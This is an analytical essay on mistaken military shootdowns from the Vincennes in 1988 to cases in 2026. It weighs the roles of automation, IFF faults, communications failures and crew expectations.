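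Scenario fulfillment is hard to test because it would fit almost any false report by a frightened operator. Fogarty also thought a simpler mistake was possible. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken the numbers for altitude, or he may have misread the range as the altitude. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling of all and said the investigation had failed to explain it.

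A second explanation is the display. To see that an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude, remember the number and read it again. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Display changes and research followed this and other proposals. Poor display design helps to explain why Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, did not notice the mistake. It does less to explain the conduct of the coordinator and the air warfare adviser, who both had the correct altitude in front of them. Crist faulted the adviser for not checking it.

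Rogers later offered a third explanation, which Dotterway (1992) tested in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. Ships sharing a data link give each track a common number. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis detected the duplicate and adopted 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the unused number 4474 to a US Navy attack jet more than 100 miles away. By Rogers's account, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the old number and read out the jet's data, which showed a fast, descending aircraft.

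The tapes confirm part of this. At 06:51 the British destroyer *Manchester* transmitted data on a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman under track number 4474. In the next minute an operator on the *Vincennes* called up that number for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots, while the airliner never exceeded 385. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but this doesn't address Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474.

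Dotterway concluded that the data supported Rogers. Her statistics add less than the match in speeds does, because they show that the reading for the jet came from a different aircraft, which was already clear from the tapes. The correlation between altitude and range was −0.997 for the airliner alone and −0.293 once she included that reading.

The timing is a problem for the theory. The second 4474 left the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, which by Fogarty's timeline was no later than about 06:53:45. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct up to then. Some operators remembered an earlier descent, between 25 and 20 miles, which would fit the theory. But one five-second look cannot explain the repeated reports of falling altitude that followed. The coordinator who made them also recalled that the number had changed to 4131 while the aircraft was still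 more than 30 miles away. No recording of Rogers's question exists, and Dotterway learned of it from him in interviews.

She described the track numbers as "one small piece of a complex puzzle". A later paper from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, also treats the mix-up as one possible explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history command, presents this explanation as fact, which is more than the record supports. The mix-up probably contributed to some of the crew's false memories, and perhaps to one false report. It did not contribute to the F-14 label, which came from the IFF box.

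### Decisions before the take-off

Other critics focus on events earlier in the day. According to Cox, Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role than air defence. That morning he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. When the helicopter crew reported gunfire, Rogers turned back at full speed and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. The task force commander approved the attack on the boats without knowing where the ship was. Cox thinks the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, and the first public version of Fogarty's report left out the entry into Iranian waters.

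Because of these decisions, the crew was in a gun battle when the airliner appeared. The ship was also about a mile from the centreline of the airway, so a routine flight to Dubai would come almost straight at it. Rogers's reasons for firing included this steady approach and the aircraft's position three or four miles off the centreline of a corridor 20 miles wide.

He had also reorganised the air defence team. His most trusted air warfare officer became his adviser but also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer took over the coordinating job, which in Crist's view removed a check on the reports from the consoles. Because the Navy had sent the ship at short notice, the crew had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, they had told friend from foe mainly by encrypted military IFF, which airliners do not carry.

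The early decision to chase gunboats does not explain why the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an F-14. The *Sides* was in the same waters and had the same intelligence warnings, but its captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship. Still, some of his reasons applied equally to the *Vincennes*, including the absence of fighter radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

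### Too little trust in the machine, or too much

Aegis never labelled Flight 655 as an airliner, so the record does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that it correctly identified one. They present the shootdown as a case of too little trust, in which the crew rejected that identification. The system supplied accurate data, but the crew had to identify the aircraft, and people entered both labels the airliner received. The ship had a programmed rule for marking tracks as assumed enemies, but it covered only objects above 55,000 feet travelling at more than 1,150 knots. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size.

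The second part is more accurate. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data. After the F-14 report, the coordinator queried the aircraft again, received only a civil-mode reply and kept calling it an F-14. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the system had produced no recommendation for him to reject. The air warfare adviser was not rejecting the system's data either. According to Crist, he trusted the men reporting to him and so did not try to check the altitude on his console.

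There is also evidence of overtrust. The supervisor believed the code on his box without checking which area the box was set to. Crist wrote that the F-14 label, once in the system, amounted to "a positive, authoritative identification". According to Cox, Carlson, on the *Sides*, kept his own assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture. The crew believed one misleading reading and neglected several accurate ones, each time settling on whatever fitted an attack, so the case is poor evidence for overtrust or neglect alone.

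### Whether the F-14 label mattered

Crowe argued that the label made no difference. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report with this endorsement, which made the argument the department's official position.

Before the airliner took off, the ship's orders had already set a very low threshold, in signal detection terms, for judging an aircraft hostile. They required operators to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and they described a suicide attack by an apparently normal aircraft as the most serious threat. Ordinary behaviour could therefore hardly show that an aircraft was harmless. The crew needed positive proof that the flight was civil and had few ways to get it. No friendly fighter was close enough to identify the aircraft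 by sight. The ship's one suitable civil radio was tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning it to reach air traffic control could take an hour.

The people who made the decision used the F-14 label. The adviser sought permission to fire on an F-14, and the task force commander cited that identification as one of his reasons for agreeing. Rogers's reasons included the military code, the F-14's weapons and the reported descent. He had also held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no fighter radar, so a hostile label did not automatically lead to a launch.

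The importance of the reported descent is harder to judge. Crowe put the first report of it 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and doubted that it was decisive. The coordinator testified that he saw no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles. If so, he first reported a descent at about 06:54:09, just after Rogers had turned the key. The adviser, however, remembered hearing continuous reports of falling altitude before then. Crist believed that the adviser's last report to Rogers, of a rapid descent towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crist also undertook to correct the instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

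## Investigations of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units twice shot down coalition aircraft that the Patriot's computer had wrongly labelled as missiles, killing three airmen. The computer assigned these labels itself, unlike on the *Vincennes*, where people entered the wrong ones. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar. The US Army classified the reports of its investigation boards, so the public evidence comes mainly from a British summary, a summary by US Central Command (which ran the war), the Defense Science Board's report and the writings of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Army's findings.

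The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no air defence role, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew acting within its orders would therefore fire at a jet only if the system had labelled it as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile.

### The Tornado, 23 March

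At 02:48 local time, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

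Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it started to descend. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

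The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, the encrypted military code. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 equipment before take-off, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason was a power supply failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

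All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes would have made no difference if the power failure silenced the whole transponder, because the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This limited contact may also explain why they had no Mode 1 codes. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had been able to see the wider air picture.

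The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also concluded that the computer would probably have changed the label if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the system prompted the crew to decide. The crew might have had time to make a radio call through the relay in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

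Central Command announced its own conclusions in May 2004. It blamed the transponder failure for the wrong label and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with the missile criteria, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and isolation, and the aircraft's route, which planners had set without allowing for where Patriot missiles could reach.

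The British account is more useful because transponders were bound to fail on some flights. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" during the war, as it had in many training exercises. An air defence plan that treated the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of a missile needed another way to catch the resulting errors.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News, citing Central Command, reported that the battery's radar, about 30 miles south of Najaf, had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command announced the incident on 25 March, and some accounts, including *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), give that as the date of the attack.

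The Defense Science Board attributed the attack to the belief that the battery was an enemy missile system. StrategyPage (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16 from its IFF signal. If this is true, no operator was at the console to accept or reject the system's identification, which was correct. StrategyPage names no source, so its account is weak evidence for either the dangers or the benefits of automatic operation.

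### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His jet was one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary.

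A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the battalion-level command post. The center marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile. Its operators concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops they were defending. Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

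The agreement between the two batteries and the center was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the center's track began with the first battery's report and both batteries' radars may have erred for the same reason.

According to the Post, the center then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley (2017) gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time to check again. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or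 forgot it under pressure.

The wording of the official summary fits Hawley's account better than the Post's. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished news story, quotes the summary as stating that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

Standby had changed the system from one that fired unless somebody stopped it to one that needed a person's approval to fire. But the same command both prepared the system for a shot and approved it, so the director could approve a shot without deciding to fire.

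Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to do so. The director had very little time to act. White radioed that he had seen the launches, and according to his father, who had spoken to Navy officials, the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds later. Hawley considered the recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

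The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command and the Defense Science Board describe a real aircraft that the system mislabelled. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system "misclassified" the jet, but in 2017 he described a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In the 2017 account, the interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker for the final approach and found the F/A-18. Better classification rules could correct the label on a real aircraft, but they may not help if interference has created a track that matches a missile in every measured respect.

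### Ghost targets

Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how interference could create such a track. A radar measures distance by timing its pulse's journey to an object and back. If two similar radars operate in the same mode and track one aircraft, the first may receive a pulse that came from the second and bounced off the aircraft. If it treats that pulse as its own, it calculates the wrong distance:

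error in distance = (c × dt + dR) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two radars' pulses, and dR is how much farther the aircraft is from the second radar than from the first. In one of Postol's examples, the second pulse arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the first radar shows a "ghost" 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

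Because the radar points upwards, the ghost is also higher than the aircraft. It also appears to move faster across the sky, because the same change in angle means a longer path at a greater distance. Postol calculates that, for some aircraft heights and radar spacings, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range Iraqi missile. The ghost would lie in the same direction as the real jet, which might help explain how an interceptor's seeker found a jet.

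Some evidence suggests that ghosts, or something like them, appeared during the war. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, who said that crews saw false ballistic missiles. He said some of these tracks were friendly aircraft and others "didn't exist at all in time and space". The AI Incident Database reproduces another part of his account, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" The problem had also occurred in the 1991 Gulf War. A Pentagon history of that war, GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, mentions a "flurry of Patriot false targets early in the war".

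Postol's explanation remains a hypothesis. He had to estimate the batteries' positions, partly from a slide in an Army briefing. Hawley's mention of interference supports the general idea, but radars can interfere with each other in other ways. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the F/A-18 case. With only two radars, the error has opposite signs at the two sites, so if one radar places the ghost beyond the aircraft, the other should place it in front. Two batteries would therefore not detect the same false missile unless a third radar was involved or the operators wrongly matched two different tracks.

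The British board found that the Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot missile hit the aircraft that the system was tracking. Ghost tracks are therefore a poor explanation for the Tornado shootdown.

### Two out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's fratricide rate of 18 per cent is two out of 11. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives three out of 12, apparently by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire.

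Two events are too few for a reliable rate. Even if each engagement were an independent trial with the same risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two mistakes and the same danger to pilots, the rate would have been 2 per cent if Patriot units had engaged 90 missiles and 100 per cent if Iraq had fired none.

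The count also leaves out every false track that a crew ignored or rejected. Riggs's account suggests there were several, so the rate cannot show whether crews accepted most false tracks or caught nearly all of them. Since both shootdowns involved the same weapon, army and style of training, comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any of these factors. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

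### The Army Research Laboratory review

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory for help in 2004 because of the fratricide rate. He wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching Patriot crews train.

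The best-known phrases associated with the review came from Vane, before it began. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" and a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed. Hawley's earlier reports also quote him on crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives the phrase as "unwarranted trust in automation". The team accepted this diagnosis but traced the causes of the problem to decisions made years before the war.

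One of those decisions concerned the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where there was more traffic and more ambiguity. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 war against Iraq, crews used it against ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for manual control. Outside experts disputed the results, but the Army considered them a success and came to rely on the mode.

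Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could. It also let users keep believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

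The training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills". Crews practised a sequence of actions until they could complete it quickly, and evaluators scored them on whether they did. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the batteries and the battalion command post. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

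Hawley's main argument is that automation had changed the crew's job, but the Army had not changed how it prepared them. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes operators who no longer control an engagement directly but supervise a computer that does. The report calls the result a "Catch-22" because the Army automates the work in the belief that the computer does it better than people, then relies on people to recognise when the computer is wrong.

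The report uses the term "positive human control" only for firing decisions that result from conscious problem solving. By that definition, a soldier who approves every recommendation by reflex does not control the weapon, even if it cannot fire without the soldier's consent. Hawley later wrote that the Army often considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

The review is strong evidence about training and design, which the team could examine directly, but weaker evidence about the two crews' states of mind. Interviews and documents gathered a year later cannot measure how alert the operators were, and Vane had asked for an explanation of how the Army had got into this position, not another reconstruction of the shootdowns. Hawley had also warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, which a specialist on the Army's investigation told him had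 "predicted everything that happened". This supports his theory, but he had already held it for 12 years when he came to the evidence. The crews who engaged all nine ballistic missiles had also learned to trust the system in the same way.

### Comparing the explanations

The available accounts allow a rough judgement of which changes could have prevented each shootdown. The F/A-18 column assumes that Hawley's later account is correct.

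| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working Mode 4 transponder | Would have prevented the shot, according to the British board | Doubtful, since a false track has no transponder |
| Missile criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons | Would probably have prevented the wrong label | Little help if interference produced a missile-like track |
| A data link to battalion headquarters | Would probably have helped | The battalion was already involved and accepted the track |
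| Separate commands for "get ready" and "fire" | No help, since the crew meant to fire | Would have prevented the accidental launch |

Missing data links explain the Tornado shootdown well but not the F/A-18 shootdown, in which communication between the batteries and the command post spread the error and made everyone more confident in it. Both Patriot crews lacked information from a source that did not share the mistake, such as an airborne radar. The Defense Science Board's complaint that Patriot, Aegis and AWACS could not reliably match their tracks therefore applies more directly to both cases than the Tornado battery's missing radio equipment does.

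The Patriot's computer applied its criteria correctly when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but the criteria were too broad for this war. They were broad so that they would also catch a missile that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had. The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence based on that classification. Those rules, written by someone else, suited a much more reliable classification. The British board's finding that both the criteria and the rules contributed is convincing, because the crew followed the rules and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

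The Tornado shootdown fits automation bias in the sense that the Patriot crew acted on a wrong label. But the Army had not told crews about the known errors, so their trust was understandable given what they had learned. Overtrust is much easier to document among the developers and commanders who had seen the test results.

In the F/A-18 case, people had already become wary of automatic firing, which is why the launchers were on standby. The operators believed the missile label, but according to Central Command, this was partly because other people agreed with them. The launch itself came from confusion about the system's mode. Riggs also described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real, which suggests they did not trust the system absolutely. There is strong evidence that the Army taught its crews to overtrust the system, but only weak evidence that overtrust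 was the deciding factor in this launch.

### What a better-trained crew could have noticed

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol coming straight at them and got no answer to their IFF query. Neither suggested a friendly aircraft, but the track was descending towards a coalition air base and following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. An anti-radiation missile also usually needs an aircraft to launch it, so the crew could have asked whether any Iraqi aircraft were flying. According to the Ministry of Defence, their training had covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Better training might have prompted the crew to ask the right questions, but an isolated battery would still have struggled to answer them in a minute.

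The crew could also have waited for the computer to change the label. This would probably have saved the Tornado, but the board, unlike the crew, knew that the track was an aircraft. If it had been an anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited. Training could reasonably teach crews to use whatever time the threat allows, but not to assume that every track labeled as a missile is an aircraft.

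Reading the console more carefully would have helped less in the F/A-18 shootdown. If interference had created a track with a missile's height, speed and descent, every number on the screen would have been consistent with the missile label. The crew would have needed to know that such tracks occurred and to check this one against a different kind of sensor. At least some people in Iraq did know, including the Raytheon technician in Riggs's story. But there was little time to check. A timeline in Postol's slides puts the flight of a short-range Iraqi missile at three to four minutes, with only 30 to 45 seconds of warning.

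Knowledge of the automatic mode would have been more useful, and it did not require anyone to recognise the aircraft. A director with this ordinary system knowledge who remembered the mode would have known that a "ready" order was in effect an order to fire, and could have first ordered the batteries out of automatic mode. But the procedure was new, the order sounded harmless, and the crew believed that a missile was seconds away. A design that depends on someone remembering a hidden setting under those conditions will sometimes fail even with good operators.

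Hawley became less optimistic about training over time. His team's first report recommended more expert crews and a larger role for them in firing decisions. By 2017, after more than a decade of further work on Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He reported that crews still made similar mistakes in the Army's tests, particularly in unscripted situations that they had not practised.

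## Mistaken shootdowns from 2020 to 2026

Four later cases help test whether the causes investigators found in 1988 and 2003 recur with other crews and newer equipment. An Iranian missile unit shot down an airliner in January 2020, and an American cruiser shot down a Navy jet in December 2024. In 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, and one American aircraft brought down another near the Strait of Hormuz. Detailed findings are public only for the 2020 and 2024 cases.

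### Flight 752, January 2020

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq that American and allied troops were using. It expected a counterstrike and moved mobile missile units to positions around Tehran. One was a Russian-made SA-15, a short-range system with a crew of three or four. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's international airport at 06:12. Less than three minutes later, the SA-15's first missile exploded beside the plane, and all 176 people on board died.

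The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) checks the official reports by Iran's accident investigation board against public evidence and classified intelligence.

According to Iran's final report, the unit's display was misaligned with north by 105 degrees. DW reported that an earlier Iranian report had put the error at 107 degrees. An aircraft leaving the airport, which lay to the southeast, would therefore have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. A person had made the error while setting up the system, but the system then showed a wrong bearing for every object, so checking the same screen again could not reveal the error.

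The misalignment does not fully explain the mistake. Missile experts told the Canadian team that it would not have affected the unit's readings of the target's speed and vertical movement, and Flight 752 was climbing like any other airliner. Iran has not disclosed how precisely the unit displayed altitude or whether the operator checked it. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may send its queries in a frequency band that civil transponders do not answer. Iran has not said whether this unit had IFF.

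According to Iran's timeline, the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile at 06:13:56. He tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the centre never recorded the message. After another 20 seconds without an answer, he fired, 43 seconds after misidentifying the aircraft. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, however, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The SA-15 has a range of only 12 to 16 kilometres, which a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover in about a minute.

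Iranian procedure forbade individual units to fire without an explicit order, so an operator who heard nothing from headquarters had to hold fire, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator had no such order. The unit was therefore only nominally in approval mode, because the launcher could fire without approval.

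The armed forces already had information that could have stopped the missile operator from firing. The request to start the airliner's engines had reached a joint civil-military centre at 05:54, and military clearance was the only measure Iran took to protect departures from this airport. Iran's report states that the measure worked as planned but does not explain why the flight's identity failed to reach the missile unit. Hajizadeh suggested that the communications network might have been overloaded or jammed, but the Canadian team found no evidence of jamming.

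Hajizadeh also said that units were on the highest alert, with "fingers … hovering over buttons to fire", and that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. The United States did not strike back that night, so if his account is right, the network had raised several false alarms before the operator made his own mistake. Those alarms are the most plausible way automation could have contributed, but Iran has released no record of the warnings. Neither government's report shows that a computer labelled Flight 752 a missile, and Iran says the operator classified it himself.

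Iran's final report blames a chain of errors by the operator. The Canadian team agrees that he probably mistook the airliner for a threat, but it focuses more on his superiors, who rated the risk to departing flights as "low", left the airspace open and failed to notice a large misalignment in a unit they were supposed to supervise.

### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed another by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire. The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later, with many conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting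 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe it.

Several of the systems that could have identified the jets were faulty. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, showing old replies, leaving out Mode 5 and not matching replies with the shared radar picture. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but the investigation still lists a fault in the messages that report each aircraft's own position and identity. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed and restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

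The crew did not expect friendly aircraft either. A change of plan had sent strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the *Gettysburg* believed every jet had landed. The two jets' tracks were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship then identified the first as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Neither account says whether a person or the Aegis system applied the missile label, so the case does not show that a classifier made the mistake.

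The published findings show the effect of a fault that nobody on watch knows about. Missiles never answer IFF. If the equipment registers a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft, silence is 100 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft, so it is strong evidence of a missile. If faults reduce the figure to 50 in 100, silence is only twice as common among missiles. These rates are invented, but the investigation found that the team on duty had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Others on the ship had known for weeks that IFF often failed, but this information was not passed up the chain of command. The team trusted the systems too much that night, largely because they did not know about the failures.

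The ship was under real threat. According to Air Force Times, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. The *Truman*'s jets had bombed Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the group, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strikes.

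Neither account gives the time between detecting the jets and deciding to fire. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an order to cease fire would have had to reach the cruiser that quickly to prevent the second. Between the launches, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

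The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Navy officials told The War Zone that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Faulty machine output therefore contributed to this shootdown, although the source of the missile label is still unknown.

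### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the two cases from the war between the United States and Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during the war's first days (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). At least one of the pilots survived and was shot down again by a missile over Iran a month later, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

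There appear to be no public findings on what the Kuwaiti crews saw, whether the jets answered IFF queries, how long anyone had to decide or whether a computer labeled them hostile. The number of separate mistakes is also unclear, because one wrong identification could have covered all three jets if they were flying together.

The F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected, and a drone boat picked him up. Two days later, US Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats against shipping and American forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, cites a New York Times report that the leading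 theory was a shot from a second F-16.

The full investigation is unfinished. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly before it went down. The pilot of the other aircraft may have misidentified the F-16, fired on the wrong track, or aimed at a drone with a missile that then homed in on the jet. Central Command's wording fits all three possibilities. Nobody has shown that automation played a part in either of the 2026 cases.

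### Which causes recur

The table sets the four cases beside the earlier ones. "Not public" means that no inquiry has released the information.

| Case | Wrong machine output | Right output misread | Missing link | Recent attack | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | IFF box showed a military code from elsewhere | Yes, altitude | No quick contact with air traffic control | Gun battle under way | About 7 minutes |
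| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Missile label | Not shown | Radio relay only; no IFF reply | War under way | 10 seconds to 1 minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Missile label, possibly a false track | Not shown | Units connected, but no independent sensor | War under way | Probably under 1 minute |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Bearing wrong by 105 degrees | Possibly, speed and climb | No answer from command | Counterstrike expected | 10 to 43 seconds |
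| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF replies missing or out of date | Not shown on the ship | Link 16 faults | Drones and missiles that night | Not public |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | War under way | Not public |
| F-16, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Drone and missile threats | Not public |

In each of the five cases with published findings, a machine displayed something false or failed to display something true. But the two Patriot cases are the only ones in which investigators say the computer itself applied the wrong label. Over Tehran, the machine gave the wrong direction and a person labeled the target a missile. The later cases therefore do not confirm that a bad classifier is the usual cause.

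Broken or missing communications are a clearer pattern. In four of the five cases, the crew had no working connection to someone who could have identified the aircraft. The exception is the Patriot F/A-18 case, in which several connected units shared the same mistake.

The crews were also expecting the kind of attack they thought they saw. The Iranian operator had reportedly heard warnings of cruise missiles and mistook an airliner for one. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had been facing anti-ship cruise missiles and mistook a jet for one. This resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that Fogarty proposed for the *Vincennes*, and it is just as hard to prove, since expecting an attack was also reasonable on both nights.

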